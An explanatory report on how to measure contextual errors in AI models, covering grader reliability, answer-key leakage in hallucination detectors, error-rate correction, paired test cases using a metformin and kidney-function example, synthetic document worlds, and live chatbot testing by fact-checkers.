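Despite these problems, a single number has advantages. Someone who has to choose one model needs an overall ranking, and a table with 11 subgroups doesn't provide one. People who read such a table will still weigh the subgroups against each other, but less openly than if they used a formula. Each developer can also look for a subgroup in which its model leads and advertise that result, which is harder with an index whose formula was fixed in advance.

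An average over many items is also more stable. The margin of error on Model A's overall score was about 15 times smaller than the margin on its score for context-dependent items, so an average is better for detecting small improvements from one version to the next. Broad scores do carry information about usefulness. Brand and Burnham expect models that improve on the three benchmarks they reviewed to also become more useful in practice, though the tasks are too self-contained to show that a model could take over a whole job.

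The weights should match the benchmark's purpose. Kan and colleagues criticise benchmarks that choose fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. They want to track the most advanced models, so they chose fields where they expect those models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and left out government and real estate. Their selection is reasonable for an investor in AI but would serve a city council poorly.

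Publishing the score for each part along with the total would serve both. Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index from nine tests in four groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general. A reader who cares mostly about coding can look at the coding tests or give them more weight. For contextual errors, a developer would need to add a group of context-dependent items and report its score and the number of items. A clinic that knew how many of its own questions depended on a patient's details could then work out the accuracy it should expect.

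## Can graders and answer keys recognise a contextual error?

A separate score for context-dependent items is only as reliable as the grader that marks them. If the grader wrongly accepts "start metformin" for a patient with an eGFR of 22, the separate score will be too high as well. Whether the grader can catch that error depends heavily on how much of the patient's case it receives.

### What each kind of grader receives

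| Grader | How it decides | What it has of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Answer match | A program compares the answer's wording with a reference answer | Only what the writer of the reference answer took into account |
| Human expert | A person applies their own knowledge | The question, plus any records or sources the testers supply |
| Language model | A model follows written instructions, often with a reference answer or marking scheme | Whatever the testers put in the prompt |
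| Trained detector | A classifier scores answers after learning from labelled examples | The answer, and sometimes a source text or the answering model's internal activity |

Suppose a grader gets only the claim "metformin is a usual first drug for type 2 diabetes" and the reference answer "metformin". The two match, whether the patient's eGFR is 90 or 22. Let V(a, c) be everything the grader receives about answer a for case c. If

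V(a, c) = V(a, c′),

the grader is equally likely to accept the answer in both cases, even if it is right for c and wrong for c′. A more capable grader has the same problem, because the deciding detail isn't in the material. A simple answer match can catch the error, but only if somebody wrote the reference answer with this patient's kidneys in mind.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested the same principle on AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated hospital record system. The study started with 193 logs of correctly completed tasks and made 416 copies, each with one planted error. Six open-weight models then graded the originals and the copies separately. The main measure was

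Δ = (share of faulty copies flagged) − (share of matching originals flagged),

so a grader that flags everything scores zero. With the same instructions throughout, the averages were:

| What the grader received | Δ, final answer unchanged by the error | Δ, final answer changed | Correct logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
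| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the graders saw only the final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct logs and were no more likely to flag the faulty ones. Giving them the patient's data made the biggest difference to false alarms. Adding the agent's explanation didn't help, and made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value.

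With the full log, the graders caught 98% of the errors in which the agent used another patient's record number. They caught only 78% of those in which the agent ignored a lab result that should have changed the order, a type of error closer to the metformin one. In 9 of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the grader wrote that a reported value contradicted the record but still called the case safe.

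The benchmark's original grader, which checks orders by fixed rules, accepted all 38 logs in which the agent had skipped a required lab test. An agent that orders the right drug without checking the patient's results may order the wrong one for the next patient.

### Errors that the marking scheme doesn't mention

To grade longer answers, testers often give a model a marking scheme with several criteria. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how well such schemes detect medical errors. They took answers that OpenAI's o3 gave to questions from three benchmarks and had another model plant one error in a copy of each. The 13 types of error included recommending a drug that is unsafe for the patient and applying a finding from one group to everybody.

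On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie between the original and the faulty copy. HealthBench had the highest AUC-ROC, at 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. Clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, and 80% of their verdicts were that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

Adding a criterion for each type of error helped the grader catch 91% of invented evidence and 62% of treatment errors, but the grader also flagged real studies as invented. Farrow and colleagues also searched for evidence on each claim in 380 pairs that had tied. This caught about 78% of the planted errors but also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been right.

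A grader can also focus on the reference answer and overlook the details of the case. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared a model grader with six medical experts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.649, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The experts concentrated on clinically important errors, while model graders relied more on overlap with the reference answer and often missed "contextual or off-target errors".

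Using several model graders may not solve this. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a grader from the same family as the answering model may miss the same errors. Ghafouri found that even combining six graders from three families raised Δ only from 0.81, for the best single grader, to about 0.85, because their mistakes largely overlapped.

### What experts notice without help

Experts can miss errors even when they know the source very well. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists and engineers graded answers about papers they had written. Each expert wrote 12 questions about three papers, and a system based on Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small open model, answered them. The experts first criticised the answers freely, then checked them against a list of possible errors.

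| Error | Experts who reported it unprompted | Experts who reported it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstands the question | 8 | 1 |
| Attributes information to the wrong paper | 3 | 2 |
| Answers a different question | 1 | 2 |
| Invents details of a citation | 1 | 8 |

The last column seems to count mainly new finds. The experts were good at noticing that an answer had misread their work, but only one noticed invented citation details without prompting, compared with eight using the checklist (the paper's text names only five of the eight). No group reread the answers without a checklist, so some of the gain may come from rereading. But that alone wouldn't explain why the gain was so concentrated in one type of error.

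One of the experts asked how diffractive optics are made and got a description of their properties and uses instead. "None of it's wrong," the expert said. "But it's not the question that was asked." A fact-by-fact check would have passed that answer.

A checklist for contextual errors could ask which person, date or place each statement is true of. It would need to be short, since the experts found this one's 34 questions tiring.

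### Detectors that can find the answer in the prompt

Trained detectors are much cheaper than experts, and some have near-perfect published scores. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets and found that many of these scores reflect how researchers built the datasets. In four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one.

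To show how much this gives away, they used a program that only compares words. It turns each answer into a list of word weights, with higher weights for rarer words, and calculates

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u and v are the two lists. The result is 1 if the answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. Take the question about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. If the reference answer is "Jon Fosse", then "Haruki Murakami" has a similarity of 0, and a program can reject it without any knowledge of literature. It appears to detect a hallucination, but it has only compared the answer with the key.

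This text matching had an AUC-ROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. A detector that reads a model's internal activity can use the same cue, because the model has just processed both answers. DRIFT, one such detector, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers with no key in the prompt. The lower figure is the relevant one for ordinary use, which has no key.

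The leak is well established, but how well the detectors work without it is less clear. DRIFT scored 0.91 on HaluBench, one of the two datasets without the leak. However, the paper gives text matching's score there as about 0.50 in one place and 0.77 in another, so HaluBench may contain giveaways of its own. On RAGTruth, the other dataset, most methods scored close to chance.

Comparing wording is an especially poor way to detect contextual errors. "Up to 2,550 mg a day" and "up to 2,000 mg a day" are worded almost identically, but only the second is correct for a child on metformin.

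### Reviewers who see the model's reasons

The labels in a dataset can also be wrong, which makes a good detector look bad. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) checked two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval, that human annotators had labelled as faithful to the article or not. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same summaries, quoting any unsupported words and giving a reason. Two of the researchers then decided on new labels for summaries where the two models and the original label did not all agree, reviewing all 41 of these conflicts in QAGS-C and 100 of the 242 in SummEval.

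With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT's from 86.0% to 90.2%. Three-way agreement between the models and the label rose from 82.6% to 88.9%. On SummEval, agreement rose by a similar amount and accuracy by less, but those figures are based on the assumption that the 142 unreviewed conflicts would have turned out like the reviewed ones.

The gain in agreement is weak evidence that the labels improved. The researchers kept every label that both models already agreed with, so relabelling could not lower agreement. If the annotators and both models all missed the same contextual error, nobody rechecked the label.

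The reviewers also saw the models' reasons before deciding, and may have deferred to them. They didn't always do so, since they sided with GPT in only 4 of the 22 cases where it alone disagreed. When one or both models departed from the rest, the reviewers agreed with them in 72 of 78 cases if they had reported an error, but in 28 of 63 if they had called the summary faithful. A quoted phrase is easy to check against the article, so the reviewers may have agreed because the models were right. The quote may also have led them to see a problem in wording they would otherwise have accepted.

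In the cardiology audit, by contrast, reviewers rejected 235 of the checker's 606 flags, so people can read a model's objections and still overrule many of them. A fairer test of relabelling would hide the models' reasons from half the reviewers and mix in summaries that everyone had agreed on.

### What a test of detectors needs

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven requirements for a dataset that tests hallucination detectors. None of the 23 existing datasets the paper reviews meets all seven.

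| Requirement | Where existing datasets fall short |
|---|---|
| Errors that models made naturally | HaluEval, HADES and FaithEval use errors that researchers planted or told a model to make |
| Test labels that people have verified | HaluEval and FACTS lack them |
| Long source documents | Only five use retrieved documents, most of them fairly short |
| Training labels with realistic mistakes | None supplies a set |
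| Both contradictions of the source and claims it can't confirm | FAVABench and ERBench don't cover these |
| Answers from several language models | HaluEval and eight others fall short |
| Several subject areas | DelucionQA covers only a car manual |

RAGTruth meets all of the seven requirements except realistic training labels, which matter for building a detector but not for testing a finished one. Chen and colleagues built their own dataset, TRIVIA+, which meets all seven. But the requirements don't include errors that depend on the details of a case, so a dataset could meet them all and contain few contextual errors.

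The first two requirements have a large effect on scores. A small model that the researchers trained as a detector had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, where a model had written the false answers on request, but 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, where the errors were natural. Labels made by a model can also inflate model graders' scores. One grader scored 0.929 against a language model's labels for TRIVIA+, but 0.692 against the human-verified ones.

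In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) had specialists label 750 summaries by ten models. Some of the source passages combined information about two unrelated people in the same profession to cause a contextual error. The best detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad summaries) of 62.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. It split summaries into claims before checking them, an approach that did badly on MontageLie's reordered stories.

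The researchers chose summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, which means detectors would do better on a random sample. In the first round of human labelling, agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance, and it improved only after they discussed their differences.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found similar difficulty in real conversations, where the best F1 score was 63.9%. The graders in these tests are now old, and current models probably do better.

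### Why known errors are easier

Model graders can do very well on some tasks. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the computer scientist Martin Monperrus asked dozens of models for his biography and marked the false statements himself. He then gave five model graders each biography and a master list of all the false facts he had found, and asked which of them the biography contained.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
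|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Precision is the share of the grader's flags that were right, recall is the share of the errors that it found, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The gap between the oldest and newest models shows how quickly graders have improved. A grader with an F1 of 0.93 is good enough to track known errors across many new biographies, which would take a person a long time.

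But the grader only had to find listed errors, such as "PhD in 2007", in the text, perhaps in other words. It didn't have to discover that they were false. Monperrus acknowledges that the method can't detect an error missing from the list. He also has no known namesakes, so the test is unlikely to include facts about someone else with the same name.

To recognise a new contextual error, a grader has to identify the case, find the detail that matters and know how it changes the answer. Whoever compiles a list of known false facts does all three in advance, but the list can't include "start metformin" because that advice is wrong for only some patients.

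### Measuring and correcting a grader's misses

Testers can measure how often a grader misses contextual errors by planting some:

1. Collect answers that experts have confirmed are right for their cases.
2. Copy each answer and change one statement to something that would be right for a different case, such as the adult dose in advice about a child.
3. Have the grader mark the originals and the copies separately, with the same material it gets in the real test.
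4. Record the catch rate h, the share of faulty copies it rejects, and the false-alarm rate f, the share of originals it rejects. The miss rate is 1 − h.

Planting contextual errors in answers saves a lot of labelling. If 2% of natural answers contain one, experts would have to read about 10,000 answers to find 200 examples.

If the true error rate is e, the grader will report a rate of

r = e × h + (1 − e) × f.

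The first term is the errors it catches and the second is the good answers it wrongly rejects. Solving for e gives

e = (r − f) / (h − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, based on answers that both people and the model have graded.

Suppose a grader rejects 120 of 200 faulty copies and 10 of the 200 originals, so h is 60% and f is 5%. On a test of 1,000 answers, in which all the errors are contextual, it rejects 160. The reported error rate is 16%, but the corrected rate is

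e = (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 20%.

Of the 160 rejected answers, about 120 are real errors and 40 are false alarms. The grader has missed another 80 errors.

The corrected figure is less precise, because h and f are estimates too. If m is the number of originals, and also of copies, and n is the number of answers in the test, the standard error is roughly

√[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − e)² f(1 − f)/m + e² h(1 − h)/m ] / (h − f).

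The standard error here is 3.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 13% to 27%. The denominator, h − f, is the same quantity as Δ in the hospital-record study. Δ was about zero when graders in that study received only the final answer, so no correction can recover an error rate from their verdicts.

The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. If the testers had measured a catch rate h of 90% on invented facts, the same formula would have given an error rate of 13% instead of 20%. Even planted contextual errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, as they were for the detector trained on HaluEval. In that case h is too high and the corrected rate is still too low.

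A catch rate measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using a single calibration for several models without justification. Suppose a second model also has a reported error rate of 16%, but its errors are subtler and the grader catches only 40% of them. If the false-alarm rate is the same, the second model's true error rate is about 31%, compared with 20% for the first.

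## What test designs would detect contextual errors?

A test in which every patient has healthy kidneys can't show whether a model takes account of kidney function, even with a perfect grader. The most direct solution is to ask about the same patient twice, with an eGFR of 90 in one version and 22 in the other. Whether the answer changes shows whether the model uses the eGFR.

### Why paired cases work

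Kalai and colleagues illustrate the principle with two unfinished sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model, an older type of language model, predicts each word from only the two words before it. Both sentences stop at "out of", so the model can't tell them apart. If it continues with "her" with probability q and "his" otherwise, its average error rate on the pair is

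½(1 − q) + ½q = ½,

whatever the value of q. More training data wouldn't help, because the model never sees the pronoun.

The result is a special case of a bound that Kalai and colleagues prove for questions with exactly one right answer:

error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt.

Here C is the smallest number of possible answers to a question, and opt is the lowest error rate that any model of the same type could achieve if it only had to judge whether a given answer was right. A trigram model can do no better than a coin toss at this judgment, so opt = ½. With C = 2, the error rate is at least ½.

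Current models process the whole prompt, so they aren't strictly blind to context. But a model that always gives "type 2 diabetes" more weight than "eGFR 22" will give the same answers as a blind one. The model that recommends metformin to everyone scored 98% on the hypothetical test of 1,000 patients, but would score 50% on a balanced set of pairs.

A stricter rule gives credit only if both answers in a pair are right, so a model that gives the same answer twice scores zero. A model that ignores the detail but varies its answers could still get both right by chance, with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. Requiring both answers to be right in each of four runs lowers that maximum to 0.4%.

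### Contrast sets and metamorphic tests

Gardner and colleagues proposed much the same method in 2020 under the name "contrast sets". They had experts make small changes to test items from ten language datasets, usually to change the right answer. The models they tested, which are now long out of date, did as much as 25% worse on the changed items. The paper also proposed counting the share of sets in which a model gets every version right, which is the strict rule for pairs.

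Software engineers have used a related method, metamorphic testing, since Chen, Cheung and Yiu described it in 1998. It helps when nobody knows the right output. A tester may not know the sine of 37.2°, but it must equal the sine of 142.8°, so a program that returns two different values has a bug. Similarly, lowering a patient's eGFR should never make a model more likely to recommend metformin, and changing the patient's surname should make no difference. A tester can check both rules without asking a doctor for the right treatment in each case.

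The model that recommends metformin to everyone would pass both of these checks, so some pairs must require a change of answer. Checks where the answer should stay the same can reveal the opposite fault, where a model reacts to details that don't matter. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) cites GSM-Symbolic, a test in which adding irrelevant clauses to maths problems lowered performance by up to 65%. The irrelevant changes in the NOHARM medical cases also lowered every model's score.

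Gu and colleagues swapped medical images in a way that changed the right answer, and GPT-5's accuracy fell sharply. Some of the new images may have been harder to read, which could explain part of the drop. This problem is easier to avoid when the test changes a single number in a patient's notes.

### A third version with the detail missing

A model could do well on pairs and still be unsafe for a patient who never mentions their kidneys. Each pair therefore needs a third version that leaves out the eGFR. A good response would ask for it or give a conditional answer, such as "metformin if your eGFR is at least 45, but not if it is below 30".

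Models often answer such questions without asking for the missing context. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, without saying where the letters came from, and all three gave wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". ChatGPT, running GPT-5, noted that the meaning depends on context, then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings.

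This is only one question, but it shows how marking can go wrong. A grader that looks for any mention of context would give ChatGPT's answer credit, even though the answer went on to invent a meaning. For the metformin question, the marking scheme should require the response to name kidney function and make no unconditional recommendation.

### Worlds in which the tester knows every fact

Questions with missing information need a reliable answer key, because a tester has to be sure that the information really is missing. In a large collection of real documents, that is hard to establish. RIKER, a method that Roig developed at the company Kamiwaza AI, avoids the problem by inventing the facts first and then writing the documents from them:

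1. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, properties, dates and amounts, and records how they are related.
2. It turns the database into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, using templates that vary the style and the order of sections. No language model writes any of the text.
3. It generates questions and computes the answers from the database. About half of the questions need one document, 40% need several, and 10% have no answer.
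4. It compares each response with the computed answer, following fixed rules.

The documents are consistent with each other. A sales agent who closes a lease also appears in the related sales reports and a manager's evaluation, so a model can confuse two agents or two leases, as it might with a real company's files.

The 2025 study tested 33 models, giving each one all the documents at once. Accuracy usually fell as the collection grew. The table shows four of the 11 models that Roig tested at all three lengths, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

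| Model | 32,000 tokens (110 documents) | 128,000 tokens (369) | 200,000 tokens (637) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 90.5% | 81.4% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 88.6% | 88.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.4% | 84.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.5% | 68.2% | 62.3% |

GLM-4.6 came second of 33 models on the shortest collection and last of 11 on the longest. Testing it only on short files would not have revealed its poor ranking on long ones. Medical records can also be long, so a test should place the same deciding detail in both short and long notes.

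Some of the unanswerable questions are about people who don't appear in any document. Others are about a detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause about pets. In the 2025 study, GLM-4.5 made no errors on these questions in the shortest collection. But there were only about 11, too few to rule out a failure rate of over 20%.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) used many more questions and found that GLM-4.5 invented an answer 1.6% to 1.9% of the time in the shortest collection, with randomness turned off. Across 35 open-weight models, the lowest rate at that length was 1.19%, and other leading models had rates of 5% to 7%. At 200,000 tokens, every model tested had a rate above 10%. Some of the rise in the lowest rate may be due to which models were tested, because only 11 could handle the longest collection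 and GLM-4.5 wasn't one of them. The study left out the proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and current models probably do better.

A model with good overall accuracy could still fail to recognise missing information. In the shortest collection, Qwen3-235B got about 90% of all questions right but invented answers to more than a fifth of the unanswerable ones.

RIKER counts any specific answer to these questions as a fabrication, but the database would allow a finer distinction. If a model states a pet deposit of $400 for a lease that has none, a program can look for another lease with a $400 deposit. A match would suggest a contextual error, meaning an answer that is right for some other case, and no match would suggest an invented figure. The amounts would have to be distinctive, or many matches would occur by chance.

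Testers can also replace a generated world when its questions leak into training data. When Roig tested four models on four collections made from different random seeds, the scores of the best models varied by less than 2% and the ranking stayed the same. That suggests testers can publish one collection, use a new one for the next round, and still compare the results.

The main drawback is that generated documents are less realistic. Roig describes success on RIKER as necessary but not sufficient for success on real documents. Leases made from templates are tidier than a doctor's notes. A generator for medical records would also need rules that link the facts to each other, so that a patient with an eGFR of 22 also has matching blood results and history.

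### Finding the step that failed

A failed pair shows that a model didn't use the eGFR properly, but not why. The model may have missed the number in the notes, not known the limit, or known both and failed to combine them. Testers can find out which by correcting one step at a time and letting the model finish.

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ClinHallu*, did this with 7,031 questions about medical images. A model had to write out its reasoning in three stages. For a question about the type of a brain scan, the stages might be:

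- Visual recognition: the fluid in the image is bright.
- Knowledge recall: fluid is bright in a T2-weighted scan and dark in a T1-weighted one.
- Reasoning integration: the scan is therefore T2-weighted.

The researchers then replaced the first stage, the second or both with a reference version, and had the model complete the rest. The average gains in accuracy for 11 models, in percentage points, were:

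| Source of the questions | Both stages replaced | Only the knowledge stage | Only the visual stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | 43.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 |
| MedFrameQA | 24.7 | 15.7 | 13.2 |
| PathVQA | 22.1 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| VQA-RAD | 20.0 | 4.6 | 15.5 |

Most of the models' errors on VQA-RAD came from misreading the images, while on MedXpertQA, a harder set, missing knowledge was the larger problem. Better image recognition would therefore help much more on VQA-RAD than on MedXpertQA, which nobody could tell from accuracy alone.

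On MedXpertQA, supplying the reference description of the image corrected 42% of the wrong answers but made 22% of the right ones wrong. Some of those right answers may have been lucky, or the reference description may have left out something the model had detected. The language model Qwen3.5-Plus wrote the reference stages, and another, Qwen3.5-27B, checked that they were complete and supported the right answer. That check doesn't guarantee that every statement in them is true.

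Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not the main bottleneck, because most models rarely made errors in the last stage once the first two were correct. That conclusion may be too generous to the models. A reference stage gives the model the relevant fact without the thousands of irrelevant ones, so the model doesn't have to choose which fact matters. Contextual errors often occur because the model fails to make that choice correctly.

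After a model answers a question about metformin incorrectly, a tester could repeat "The patient's eGFR is 22" in one copy of the prompt and, as a control, add an equally prominent but irrelevant result, such as a normal potassium level, to another. A third copy would state metformin's kidney-function limit without repeating the eGFR. If only the eGFR reminder corrects the answer, the model probably overlooked the number. If stating the limit corrects it, separate questions about metformin can show whether the model didn't know the limit or failed to apply it.

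### A small benchmark built from the metformin example

To test whether a model takes kidney function into account when it recommends a first drug for type 2 diabetes, a team could write notes for 200 adult patients and make three versions of each. The first version gives an eGFR of at least 60 and contains nothing that rules out metformin, the second gives an eGFR below 30, and the third leaves out kidney function. The question would specify current US labelling, because the eGFR limit for metformin differs between countries. The team would avoid values from 30 to 45, where the label advises against starting metformin but doesn't forbid it.

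The marking rules could be:

- With a healthy eGFR, the plan has to include metformin at a suitable dose.
- With an eGFR below 30, the plan has to leave out metformin and name a suitable alternative.
- A pair earns one point if both of those answers are right, and nothing otherwise.
- With the eGFR missing, the response has to ask about kidney function or explain how the choice depends on it. A recommendation followed by general advice to see a doctor earns nothing.

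Some simple strategies would then have these expected scores. The last row is a hypothetical good model whose occasional errors are independent:

| Strategy | Healthy eGFR | eGFR below 30 | Pair score | eGFR missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends metformin to everyone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never recommends metformin | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Chooses between those two answers at random | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
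| Always asks for the eGFR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Uses the eGFR, with a few errors | 97.5% | 97.5% | 95% | 90% |

The team should report the last two columns separately, because plain accuracy over all 600 items would be 33% for both the model that ignores kidney function and the over-cautious model that asks for an eGFR already in the notes. Stating these rules in the prompt would make the test an open rubric, but it would also cue the model to consider kidney function, so the prompt should say only that asking for missing information earns credit.

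For a pair score of 95%, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 0.030,

or about 3 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 92% and 98%. The calculation uses 200 pairs instead of 400 answers because each pair gets one score. Halving the margin would take 800 pairs. Even a perfect score on 200 pairs would leave room for a failure rate of up to 1.5%, by the rule of three.

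To estimate how often the model would be right in a clinic, the team would have to weight the separate scores by how common each kind of patient is. The pair score doesn't provide this estimate, because half the patients in the pairs have severely reduced kidney function.

A model might also learn to avoid metformin whenever a low eGFR appears anywhere in the text. To catch this, the team could add a few dozen pairs in which the low value is someone else's. If the notes say that the patient's wife has an eGFR of 22 and the patient's own is 90, metformin is still suitable. Other pairs could change the patient's eGFR from 90 to 80, which shouldn't affect the answer either.

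### Cost, disagreement, leakage and unnatural edits

Checking the items would probably cost more than running the models. If two doctors each spend 15 minutes on the three versions of each patient's notes, the 200 sets would take 100 hours in total. Using natural cases instead would take far more work, because few patients have an eGFR below 30, and the team still wouldn't have matching records that differ only in the eGFR.

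Disagreement between experts matters more for pairs than for single questions, because one disputed answer makes the whole pair unreliable. In the ClinHallu study, two people with medical backgrounds agreed 96.2% of the time on whether an answer was correct. If disagreements were independent, they would agree on both answers in about 93% of pairs. A model's score of 95% would mean little unless the test's designers had first resolved or removed the disputed pairs.

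However, removing every disputed pair makes the benchmark easier than practice. Doctors still have to decide what to do for patients with an eGFR of 35. The team could put these cases in a separate set and accept any answer that explains the considerations on both sides. It should also publish the number of pairs it removed.

Once the items are public, a developer may train on them, deliberately or not. Keeping some patients private helps, but others then have to trust the team's reported results. The team can also regularly write new patients and new values, as RIKER does. A model that scores 95% on the published pairs and 80% on new ones has probably learned the published set. New values alone may not be enough if every item has the same layout, because a model can learn that the test is always about kidneys. Mixing in pairs about age, pregnancy, drug interactions and place would make that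 shortcut less useful.

Careless edits can give away the answer or make a case impossible. If a writer changes the eGFR to 22 but leaves a normal creatinine level in the same blood test, a careful model could reasonably flag the mismatch as a possible typing error. An added sentence can also stand out from the text around it. Roig criticizes "needle in a haystack" tests, which hide a random fact in a long document, because a fact that doesn't belong there is easier to find. One check is to show doctors both versions and ask which one was edited. If they choose correctly much more than half the time, the edits should be revised.

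### Testing with real use

A fixed benchmark tests only the details its writers thought of, and usually tests a model without the search tools and hidden instructions of a finished product. Fact-checkers and journalists have therefore started to test chatbots as the public uses them. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes one such project. The British fact-checking charity asks leading models the same questions every day and assesses the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

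The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks of daily questions to chatbots. Staff hand-marked repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as if it were current. Where rules differ between the four nations of the UK, several models stated the rules for one part as if they applied everywhere.

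Both are contextual errors, one of date and one of place. For example, prescriptions are free in Scotland, but most working-age adults in England pay for them, so an unqualified answer about the charge is wrong for one of the two countries. A checker who compared such an answer with an English government website could mark it correct even if the question came from Scotland.

Asking the same question every day also creates paired cases without anyone having to write them. When a rule changes, so does the right answer, which means that correctness depends on the date. The answers before and after the change show how long each chatbot takes to start giving the new answer. A fixed answer key can't measure this delay, and grading against one would mark the new answer wrong. Consistency scores should also be interpreted carefully, since a model that keeps giving last month's answer would get a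 perfect score.

Live tests can also find mistakes that a benchmark writer might not think to include. Full Fact reports that Grok, xAI's chatbot, identified a video of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv and mistook police footage of a recent rally in London for footage of a 2020 protest. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026) reports that a Washington Post investigation before the November 2026 US midterm elections found wrong congressional districts, misidentified candidates and nonexistent races in AI-generated voter guides. A guide to the wrong district can be accurate in every detail and still be useless to the voter who asked for it, while an invented race is wrong for every voter.

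These projects are much smaller than an automated benchmark. Twenty-two questions can reveal a fault, but not how common it is across all the questions people ask. A larger study, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries mark more than 3,000 answers about the news. One criterion was whether an answer provided enough context. This criterion is related to contextual errors but broader, since an answer can lack background without being wrong for the person who asked.

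Repeating one question also keeps the user's circumstances the same. Full Fact's method can show that a chatbot omits Scotland, but only a second question from somebody who says they live there would show whether the chatbot uses the user's location. Full Fact could add this test with little extra work by asking some of its questions four times, once for a user in each UK nation.

Developers can examine a far wider range of questions by checking samples of production traffic, the conversations people have with the released product. OpenAI, for example, has checked ChatGPT conversations for factual errors. Such a sample reflects how often people ask each kind of question, so it gives a better estimate of the overall error rate than any set of invented patients. It also includes vague wording, long conversations and unusual combinations of details that a test writer would miss.

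Grading real conversations probably undercounts contextual errors, especially those where the model should have asked a question, because the grader knows only what the user told the model. If somebody asks about metformin without mentioning that their eGFR is 22, which is too low to take it safely, the grader can't tell that the advice was wrong for them and marks it correct. A larger sample doesn't fix this. Outsiders also can't easily repeat these checks, because the conversations are private.

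A developer could recover some of the missing information by asking a sample of users, with their consent, a follow-up question about the detail that matters. It could also search for conversations in which users correct the model, for example by writing "I'm in Scotland" after an answer about England. Only people who notice a mistake can correct it, so the number of corrections is a poor measure of how many mistakes the model makes. But corrections are a good source of new test items because they show which details the model assumed. A test writer can turn the Scotland correction into a pair of items that ask the same question for England and Scotland, then add a third that doesn't name a place.
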